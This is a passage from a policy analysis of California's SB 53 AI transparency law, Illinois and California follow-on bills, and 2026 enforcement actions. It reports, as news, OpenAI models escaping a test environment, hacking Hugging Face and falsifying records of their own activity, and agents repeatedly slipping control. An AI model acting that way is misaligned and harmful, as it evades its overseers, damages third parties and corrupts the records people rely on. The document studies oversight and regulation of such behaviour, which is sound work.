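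Her remark is good evidence that little information was getting through, but it hardly suggests that companies were breaking the law. Seven months after SB 53 took effect, the chair of the committee that had analysed the bill could not tell whether the law was working, partly because the first annual report was not yet due. The office could have forwarded individual incident reports sooner, if it had any. Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that nothing at the frontier companies would have met the reporting thresholds when the law passed.

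Most of what outsiders know about the hack comes from OpenAI's voluntary account and a late-August report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate. OpenAI restricted their investigation to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had not really covered OpenAI's organisational failures. He thought it was still unclear what the company knew and when.

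OpenAI deserves some credit for cooperating, since no state AI law clearly required it to publish anything. But a company that volunteers information can decide which questions outsiders may investigate. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI and got little, while California's attorney general opened an investigation. Another problem with relying on voluntary disclosure, Arnold and Llerena note, is that companies that disclose their failures attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

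### Whether SB 53 required a report

Nothing in the published accounts of the Hugging Face hack comes close to the harm that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require. That leaves the branch on deception. Arnold and Llerena break it into conditions that must all hold, and conclude that it is unclear whether the hack meets them:

- **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later reported that they had falsified part of the record of their own activity, which makes this condition much easier to meet.
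- **It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.** KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's exclusion is narrower than that. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met, and the text supports them.
- **The incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the hack injured nobody, did limited financial damage and was a long way from mass casualties.

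The third condition, that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, is easier to meet than it first appears. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control as possible routes to catastrophe, and the Hugging Face hack involved both. An incident must also be able to demonstrate increased risk without causing a catastrophe, because otherwise the deception branch would add nothing to the branch that covers catastrophic harm. However, almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little, so "materially" must exclude some increases.

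Snow's position was therefore defensible, but the statute did not require it, and the case for requiring a report grew stronger about two weeks after he testified, when the outside investigators published their findings. This shows a flaw in the rule's design, as Arnold and Llerena argue. An incident report is meant to help officials find out whether a model deceived its developer or showed a new level of danger, but under SB 53 the duty to report may depend on already knowing the answers.

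Even a mandatory report might have added little. If OpenAI discovered its models' role on the day it announced it, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 5 August. OpenAI could have met the requirements with less information than it had already published on its website by then. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and what precautions it would take before restarting the tests. SB 53 doesn't require developers to answer any of these questions in an incident report. Lowering the reporting threshold without requiring more detail would produce more reports, but officials might not learn much more from them.

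### What legislators removed in September 2025

The high threshold resulted partly from late amendments. The Assembly committee's analysis lists several changes, including one that narrowed "certain categories" of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. Winshell described one such category: the July 2025 draft would have required developers to report the theft or unauthorised modification of model weights that could lead to safety risks, but an amendment on 5 September limited the duty to cases of injury or death.

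This is a large gap, because stolen weights can be dangerous long before anyone gets hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, told Winshell that someone with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. Under the final text, a developer need not report a theft of weights if it has caused no death or injury and fits none of the other categories of reportable incident. SB 53's whistleblower section keeps a slightly wider definition, which also counts thefts that cause property damage, but that definition helps determine which employees the law protects and doesn't affect what companies must report.

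The change to the rule on stolen weights probably would not have changed the outcome of the Hugging Face case, where the attack went outward from OpenAI's own systems. Another amendment on the committee's list may matter more for such incidents. It removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and made developers send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. If OpenAI had assessed the risks of using it internally, the earlier version of the bill might have made some of that assessment public. Under the final law, outsiders cannot tell whether the office received a summary.

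New York might have required reports of such incidents. Winshell reported that the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if the harm had not yet occurred. But by July 2026, Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois all used the same definition of a critical safety incident, so an event outside California's definition doesn't have to be reported in the other two states either.

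### The state's reply and Wiener's claim

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is correct, because the theft of an AI company's payroll data is not a critical safety incident, and an office that received a report of every such theft would have trouble finding the important reports. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues describes how to sort incident information as one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

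But the reply does not address the complaint about this incident, in which an AI model carried out the attack. The Legislature wrote in its findings that incident reporting would let the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models that may threaten the public. Models that escape a test and attack another company fit that description well, so the definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow for the Legislature's stated purpose. A narrow reporting law can still be a reasonable choice, and Reason Foundation praises SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. Yet the state's position was that nobody had to report the Hugging Face hack, which was a demonstrated risk.

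Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because several "pathways" could have triggered it. The bill required audits and gave the attorney general access to unredacted records. It also set penalties for models that caused property damage or theft, even if no one was killed or injured, according to the Assembly committee's summary. These provisions support a weaker version of Wiener's claim, that the state would have had a right to information about OpenAI's safeguards even if the hack itself had not counted as a reportable incident.

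They don't prove that the state would have learned of the hack sooner. An annual audit could easily have missed a problem that developed over a few weeks, and a court might have had to decide whether the hack triggered a penalty. Wiener wrote SB 1047 and was running for Congress when he made the claim, so he had reasons to present its veto as a harmful mistake. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong, though he didn't think the work was finished.

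### How legislators learned anyway

Mission Local reported that, since the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. SB 53 did not cover these incidents either, according to Mission Local.

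Officials nevertheless acted on what they had learned. In late October, the Assembly held an oversight hearing on SB 53's results, where legislators questioned AI executives and experts about companies losing control of AI agents (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations, including wider incident reporting, and referred to dozens of recent cases of models escaping test environments. By then, OpenAI had also asked for a stronger law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

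This evidence supports the stepping-stone prediction less than the sequence of events suggests. The public learned the facts about the Hugging Face hack from its victim, OpenAI's voluntary disclosure and outside investigators, and those facts would probably have alarmed legislators even if SB 53 had never passed. Confidential filings may also have influenced the November recommendations, because the state agency that wrote them consulted the Office of Emergency Services, but outsiders can't check this.

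A serious incident fell outside SB 53's definition of one, so California officials now know where their reporting rule fails. They could not have learned this without the law, and it is useful to anyone drafting the next rule. But they learned it from having the law, not from the information the law was meant to produce.

### Measures to track

From 2027, a reader can track the information with a few simple measures, starting with the number of reports that the Office of Emergency Services receives. Its annual report has to cover the incidents it has reviewed, which may leave out some that members of the public reported. The count means little unless the reader compares it with the number of serious incidents that became known by other means in the same period. A count of zero could mean that frontier AI had a safe year, that the reporting threshold was too high or that companies were failing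 to report. Given the Hugging Face hack, a zero for 2026 would hardly be evidence of safety.

Internal-use summaries need a separate count. If all five companies on Winshell's list filed every quarter, the office would receive 20 summaries a year. A much lower number could mean that companies had chosen slower schedules or were making few assessments, and legislators could ask which was the case. The office could probably give legislators the number without revealing anything about the contents.

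The share of information made public is harder to measure. For frameworks and transparency reports, a reader can note how much each company has redacted and whether it gives specific reasons. For incidents, a reader can use Arnold and Llerena's list of twelve unanswered questions as a checklist, recording how many have a public answer after each incident and whether each answer came from the developer, the victim, a journalist or the state. If the state provides almost none of the answers for several years, the public is learning almost nothing from mandatory incident reporting.

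The most important measure is how many facts legislators learned only because of the mandate. For each fact about AI risk that legislators rely on, the reader can check whether it was already public and, if so, who revealed it. The best evidence would be a committee analysis citing a pattern from the office's annual report that no company or journalist had disclosed.

This count is harder to make because leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required them. Even if a fact appeared in a company's 2024 framework, the law may be the reason the company still discloses it. Anthropic argued in its letter supporting SB 53 that, without a mandate, competition could push companies to scale back their disclosures. The count should therefore compare a company's disclosures with what it would publish now if it were free to stop. The best clues to that will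 come from developers the law does not cover.

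## Tracing what later state bills build on

If legislators are learning from developers' disclosures, later bills and the reasons legislators give for them should show it. By December 2026, Illinois had passed a law modelled on SB 53, and California had passed two laws about auditing AI. The published debates over these laws contain no clear case of a legislator relying on information that SB 53 required a developer to disclose.

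### How to code a bill

Social scientists "code" documents by sorting their contents into fixed categories, so that two people can classify the same material separately and compare results. For follow-on bills, a coder can work in five steps:

1. Collect all the bills that extend, tighten, copy or replace a transparency law, including those that failed. Record the date of each version, because a bill's number can be older than its subject. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, the Illinois bill began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that one of the California bills started out dealing with how long occupational therapists keep client records.
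2. Compare each version with the earlier law and mark which clauses legislators copied, changed or added. Use the official text, because summaries contain mistakes. Dougherty, for example, gives the property-damage threshold in Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk as $1 million, but the statute sets it at $1 billion.
3. Read the findings, committee analyses, testimony and floor statements, and list every fact that someone gives as a reason for the bill. Note who gave it and what that person thought about regulation beforehand.
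4. Trace each fact to its source and give it one of the codes in the table below.
5. Check whether legislators changed the bill after they learned the fact.

| Code | What belongs in it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Mandated disclosure | A fact that a developer published or reported because a transparency law required it | Legislators learned from the law, if the fact was not already public |
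| Voluntary disclosure | A fact that a developer published without a legal duty | Legislators learned something, but not because of the law |
| Outside incident | An event that victims, journalists or researchers revealed | Events drove the bill |
| Another state's text | Wording or a requirement that legislators took from elsewhere | The earlier law spread |
| Nothing | General arguments with no specific fact behind them | A ratchet, or just ordinary politics |

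A company's opinion about policy counts as a disclosure only if it reports a fact about the company's own models or practices. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so anything a developer published before then was voluntary under that law. For later documents, the first two codes can be hard to tell apart, and a coder should record the doubt instead of guessing.

Committee records sometimes show where a change came from. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 in 2025, its staff wrote that the amendments added recommendations from the report of Governor Newsom's working group, so a coder can match those changes to the report. If disclosures under SB 53 shape a later California bill, the same committee's analyses are a good place to look for a similar note.

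### Why copied wording shows little

Most of the Illinois law comes from California's SB 53. The Illinois General Assembly copied the bill's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, as well as its list of ten topics for a frontier AI framework. This shows that SB 53 spread, but a state can copy a law without knowing whether it works.

Illinois had other reasons to copy, none of which depended on what developers disclosed. AI companies wanted the states to have matching rules. Dougherty reported that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April 2026 that Illinois, California and New York could together set a national direction through "aligned frameworks". Copying a finished text also saves drafting time, and supporters can point out that another governor has already signed it.

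A bill that copies an earlier law also copies its faults, so a shared fault can be a sign of copying. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026 with a copied definition of a reportable incident. The Hugging Face hack, which they could not have known about, later exposed how narrow that definition was.

The changes are more informative, because someone had to ask for them. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California gives them 15 days. That change appears to be copied too, since *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that New York also uses 72 hours. Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. SB 53 has no such rule. If the request came from someone who had struggled to compare the California reports,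 this would be a small example of learning, so a coder should find out who made it. The largest change is the audit.

### What the Illinois audit requires

A company must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with one section of the act, which covers the frontier AI framework, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor has to examine them only as far as the company's framework deals with them.

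Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result. The auditor must show that it is competent, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are also entitled only to a redacted report, so the auditor will see material that officials may never see.

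An auditor could find that a company had fully followed its framework even though its model was dangerous. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, acknowledged this when Pritzker signed it. He told Dougherty that the next step would be for outsiders to evaluate the risks themselves and judge when a model is ready for release.

The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the whistleblower rules and a requirement that large developers file an ownership statement start then, while frameworks and audits start in 2028. From that year, coders should count published audit findings as mandated disclosures. A developer can comply with the act by following a federal standard only if that standard requires comparable audits, which makes it harder for a weaker federal rule to replace the state's own.

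### Who supported SB 315, and for what reasons

The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5. The House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour.

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, said that audits would be expensive for startups and that Illinois was departing from a framework three states were supposed to share. His complaint about expense is weak for now, because the audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports his reply that this threshold will mean less as the industry grows.

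Legislators added rules on who may work as an auditor after the Senate's Republican leader complained that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from doing the job. They also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Schweikert reported that these amendments drew on requests from Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency, Secure AI and Anthropic.

Legislators and witnesses gave reasons that fall under every code:

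- Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said the provisions "closely mirror" the laws in New York and California, according to WAND, a local television station. This is another state's text.
- At the signing, Didech spoke of a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired and of an attack on a town's water utility in which someone had used AI. These are outside incidents.
- Didech also alluded to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had said was too powerful to release to the public. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to announce that it is holding a model back, so this is best coded as a voluntary disclosure.
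- Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, pointed to how quickly people had taken up ChatGPT and said the state needed "outside reporting rather than reporting from within". She named no report that had misled anyone, so her argument for audits goes under "nothing".
- Wisor testified that three leading developers had reported, in their own safety evaluations, that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. This could be a mandated disclosure.

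Wisor's testimony is the closest thing in the Illinois record to learning from a transparency law. SB 53 requires summaries of evaluations like those he referred to, but developers also published such summaries before it took effect, and Schweikert's account does not date the ones Wisor had in mind. Even if all three came from 2026, they would not explain the audit requirement. A finding that models can help build weapons is a reason to require safeguards, but it does not show that developers' statements are unreliable, which would be a reason to require audits. Wisor also worked for a group that already wanted more regulation, and he would probably have used any alarming fact he could find.

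Illinois therefore offers little evidence for telling a stepping stone from a ratchet. Legislators added an audit duty without showing that any disclosure had revealed a need for it, which fits a ratchet. But they also delayed the duty and tightened its wording in response to criticism, and audits are a sensible response to nobody checking what developers publish, which fits a stepping stone. The no-effect explanation also remains possible, although it doesn't account for the wording.

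Illinois is also a poor place to look for substitution, because it had no earlier law of its own that opponents could call sufficient. The nearest equivalent was Kudon's appeal to a shared framework, which failed to stop the audit. Moore (2026) reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that Edly-Allen had sponsored a broader bill, which Anthropic supported, with added protections for children using chatbots, but switched to SB 315 during the negotiations because of "recommendations and red lines". The switch might reflect pressure to stay close to California's text, but SB 315 was one of eight AI bills in a package, so legislators may have meant to address children's safety elsewhere.

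### California's AB 1405 and SB 813

California offers a better test of substitution because it already had a transparency law when it took up audits again in 2026. Legislators had repeatedly removed audit requirements from bills. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis, listed SB 53 and several bills on chatbots and health care as examples, and noted that no bill with an audit requirement had yet become law in the state.

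The committee's staff took their explanation from the bills' opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups had written in a letter that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with few standards for audits or auditors' conduct. The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit and how. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, were meant to supply those rules. Both became law in September 2026.

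Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. A coder working from that press release might record an audit requirement like the one in Illinois, but the final texts contain none:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
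| Who has new duties | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | AI auditors | A state agency and the assessors it designates |
| Must a large frontier developer undergo an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| What is voluntary | Disclosing more than the law requires | Hiring an auditor | Seeking designation, or hiring a designated assessor |
| Main dates | In force in 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Registration of auditors from 1 January 2029 | Criteria for assessors by 1 January 2028 |

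From 2029, the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit checks the internal controls and processes that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign a person to audit a company where that person had material responsibility for the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months. Illinois has neither rule. But under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company, which doesn't have to show it to anyone else.

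SB 813 creates a second category, the independent verification organisation, which is an auditor the agency has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI. Under an explicit provision, no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit. A company that falls short of a standard under the act is not liable for that alone. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

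Neither law is limited to frontier developers, and both affect them only as possible customers. If Anthropic chose in 2029 to pay a firm to check its compliance with SB 53, that firm would have to be registered, but Anthropic could also lawfully choose not to have an audit.

Legislators weakened SB 813 considerably before passing it. The June 2026 version would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, including criteria for whether a system's risk was low enough for its intended use. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every field that uses AI, and TechNet warned of a patchwork of state standards. The final version has no commission. An earlier draft would also have made the assessors report every year on whether existing safeguards were adequate. The final law has them report to the Legislature on their methods, governance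 and funding, but not on their findings.

### What the two California laws favour

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July 2025, describes a state register of AI auditors. Newsom signed SB 53 almost three months later, so disclosures under that act could not have inspired the register. The first AI-related version of SB 813, which would have let private bodies certify models, also seems to be older than SB 53, because its summary of existing law does not mention that act.

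Disclosures could still have persuaded legislators to pass an old idea, but the committee's analysis of SB 813 gives no sign of it. The staff cited the Illinois bill, a federal draft, and cases such as an airline booking system that put American Airlines' own flights first. They also quoted a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models, but that essay is a policy opinion, not a disclosure. The staff described SB 53 only as existing law and cited nothing developers had published under it. When Newsom signed SB 813, McNerney gave that week's news about AI threats and Washington's inaction as his reasons.

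This silence is only weak evidence against the stepping-stone prediction, because SB 53 had been in force for only six months and the state's first summary of incident reports was not due until January 2027.

The two laws are somewhat stronger evidence against the ratchet hypothesis. A year after SB 53, California's legislators put no new duty on developers and removed much of what SB 813 had contained, even though AI companies were calling for audits and Illinois was about to require them. One year without tightening cannot refute a prediction about several rounds of it.

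It is not yet clear whether SB 53 and AB 1405 will be stepping stones to mandatory audits or substitutes for them. Opponents of mandatory audits have argued that there are no qualified auditors, an argument that should weaken once the register exists. If California then requires audits, AB 1405 will have been a stepping stone, though SB 53 will have contributed little. If opponents instead say that voluntary assessments are enough, and former supporters of mandatory audits agree, the two laws will have been substitutes.

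### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. That August, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane, asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state law by following federal and international frameworks (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its models' part in the Hugging Face hack, the company asked California to make SB 53 stricter. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major lab to call for changes to the law.

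Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, such as a model getting past another organisation's security controls. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These changes would address a gap because they would cover models before release, when SB 53 requires no transparency report.

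One reading is that OpenAI learned from its own failure. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the company paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, and that it described its new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI wrote in September that it had expanded monitoring during training and evaluations. A company that has taken such precautions has a good reason to want its rivals to take them too, since they could otherwise gain by being careless. This motive is selfish, but everyone would still be safer if rivals took the same precautions.

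On the less flattering reading, costly rules protect large companies from small ones. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff and technology could form a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had made a similar point when it opposed state rules a year earlier, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not. Kimura added that the rules might be needed anyway and that both readings could be true.

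The revenue threshold is the best way to tell the two readings apart. If the monitoring rule applied only to developers above SB 53's limit of $500 million, it would cost startups nothing, so it wouldn't protect OpenAI from their competition. The moat reading would become much more convincing if OpenAI lobbied to extend the rule to small developers. It would also help to know whether OpenAI supports duties beyond what it already does, such as reporting its monitoring findings to the state.

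OpenAI's record on other bills is mixed evidence. It supported four California bills in 2026, including ones on independent assessments and standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. AB 1405 and SB 813 require nothing of OpenAI, so supporting bills of that kind committed it to little. But it also backed the Illinois law, which will require it to undergo audits.

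An incident that the victim had already made public prompted OpenAI's request, so the timing fits the no-effect explanation best. The request is also weak evidence against substitution, because OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, is treating the law as something to build on rather than as proof that the state has done enough. However, The Next Web notes that OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly. A company that expects new rules may propose a modest one in the hope of avoiding a stricter one. If legislators adopted OpenAI's version and dropped the wider incident reporting that Newsom's administration recommended in November, that would be evidence of substitution.

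### Bills for 2027 and evidence of learning

As of early December 2026, no bill to amend SB 53 appeared to have been prefiled for 2027. This means little, because California's new Legislature does not convene until 7 December. Leathley reported that lawmakers at the October hearing on SB 53 called for a "comprehensive" set of AI rules, so bills are likely. Someone other than Scott Wiener will have to sponsor them, because he won a seat in Congress in November, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. A bill from a lawmaker who had doubted the need for SB 53 would be especially informative, because something must have changed that lawmaker's mind.

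Strong evidence that legislators learn from disclosure would be a fact that first became known through a mandated report and then visibly changed a bill. Suppose the Office of Emergency Services reveals that, in most of the incidents it reviewed, no one who could stop the model was on duty. A pending bill covers only reporting deadlines, but two months later a committee adds a requirement to have someone who can stop the model on duty at all hours, and its analysis cites the office's finding. The bill's version history would show that the requirement appeared only after the report.

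Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a trail has a 20% chance of appearing within a few years if SB 53 is a stepping stone, and a 0.5% chance if the law has no effect. Finding the trail would give a likelihood ratio of 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 in favour of the stepping-stone explanation, which is strong evidence but far below the 1,000 or so that Fairfield and Charman would call decisive. Not finding it would give a ratio of 80 ÷ 99.5, or about 0.8, which would lower the odds by only about a fifth. This imbalance is typical of smoking-gun evidence.

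## Reading enforcement actions and their absence

Enforcing a modest law can also help legislators write stronger ones. Investigators can find out things a company would never put in a report, and a failed case can show which duties need rewriting. But the largest case any authority brought against a frontier developer over safety testing in 2026 rests on laws much older than SB 53. As of early December 2026, there appeared to have been no suits or penalties under SB 53.

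### A scale of enforcement

Enforcement usually moves through six steps, and each takes more effort and stronger evidence than the one before:

1. **Outside complaint.** A watchdog, employee or rival accuses a company of breaking the law. This costs little and shows only that someone thinks there was a violation.
2. **Inquiry.** Officials ask questions or open an investigation. They think the matter deserves some staff time, but may have no view yet on who is right.
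3. **Subpoena.** Officials legally demand documents or testimony. They want facts that the company has not volunteered, though the facts may clear it.
4. **Lawsuit.** Officials believe they can prove a violation, and have to name the law they are relying on. Their allegations are still one side's account.
5. **Penalty.** The company pays. If a court imposed the penalty, it found a violation. A settlement shows less, because companies often settle without admitting anything.
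6. **Court-ordered change in practice.** A judge orders the company to do something differently and can punish it for disobeying. This is the strongest sign that the law affects how companies behave, provided someone checks that they obey.

For each action, an observer should also record which law officials used and how they learned the facts. A penalty under consumer law, based on a journalist's discovery, would show that the state can punish AI companies, but not that the transparency law had helped.

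### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out the company's risk thresholds. The Midas Project said this level triggers special safeguards against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

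OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in testing, according to the company, which told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

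The dispute is partly about what the framework required, and OpenAI's position on that point looks weak. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's account and cites two outside analysts who found the wording clear. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the same on X. All of them favour stricter oversight, so their agreement is weak evidence by itself. A better argument is that SB 53 would have let OpenAI rewrite the rule before the release, but OpenAI instead explained what the rule meant in the safety report for the model in question. If a company can do that whenever a rule becomes inconvenient, the duty to follow its own framework constrains it very little.

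The dispute is also about whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's system card, the safety report it published with the model, describes results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The model completed 80% of a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 53%. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. Its improved autonomy may still have fallen short of the level OpenAI had in mind, which the company had not specified.

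The office of California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public action seems to have followed, so the allegation is still an outside complaint. After the Hugging Face hack in July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for models it used internally. That makes the February complaint look more important but doesn't settle whether the February release broke the law.

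### California's investigation of OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted on the Hugging Face hack by announcing a formal investigation in September 2026 and serving a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) states that he served the subpoena "yesterday" and had announced the investigation "last month". Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* dates the subpoena announcement to a Thursday, which was 1 October.

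The investigation was public by 6 September, when Drecksler (2026) summarised a Politico report on it in his newsletter. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", so informal contact probably began earlier. Drecksler also noted that Bonta had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. This agreement may give Bonta authority over OpenAI independently of SB 53.

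The official announcement describes an investigation of the hack and wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with "California laws". Drecksler's account of the laws Bonta listed includes consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law, but not SB 53.

The legal grounds became clearer on 16 November, when Bonta sued OpenAI. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and, in the weeks before the hack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had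 identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The allegations about misleading statements and broken policies closely resemble breaches of SB 53. SB 53 punishes such breaches with fines, but Bonta is also asking for an order that would make OpenAI stop risky practices. He may have preferred older law because the Unfair Competition Law allows such orders. That law also covers any "unlawful" business practice, so the state's lawyers could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support their claim under it. Finding out whether SB 53 plays a part therefore requires reading the detailed claims and any later amendments, not just the caption.

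The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state got this figure through its investigation, which followed an incident that its own emergency office had said nobody needed to report. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had separately notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaving models by 30 September. The two figures are compatible because the first counts incidents and the second counts affected organisations.

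Even a subpoena may not get officials all the facts. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers as little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This is the opposing side's account, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. A court dispute over the missing documents would help show who is right.

### Actions under older laws

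The main actions of 2026 were:

| Date | Action | Step | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Midas Project accuses OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex | Outside complaint | SB 53 |
| June | Florida sues OpenAI over ChatGPT | Lawsuit | Florida law, which has no equivalent of SB 53 |
| August | Fifteen states demand answers from OpenAI | Inquiry | Consumer protection and data privacy |
| September | California opens a formal investigation of OpenAI | Inquiry | California law generally |
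| 30 September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI | Subpoena | California law generally |
| By mid-October | Federal Trade Commission subpoenas Anthropic and OpenAI | Subpoena | Federal consumer protection |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Lawsuit | Unfair competition and public nuisance |

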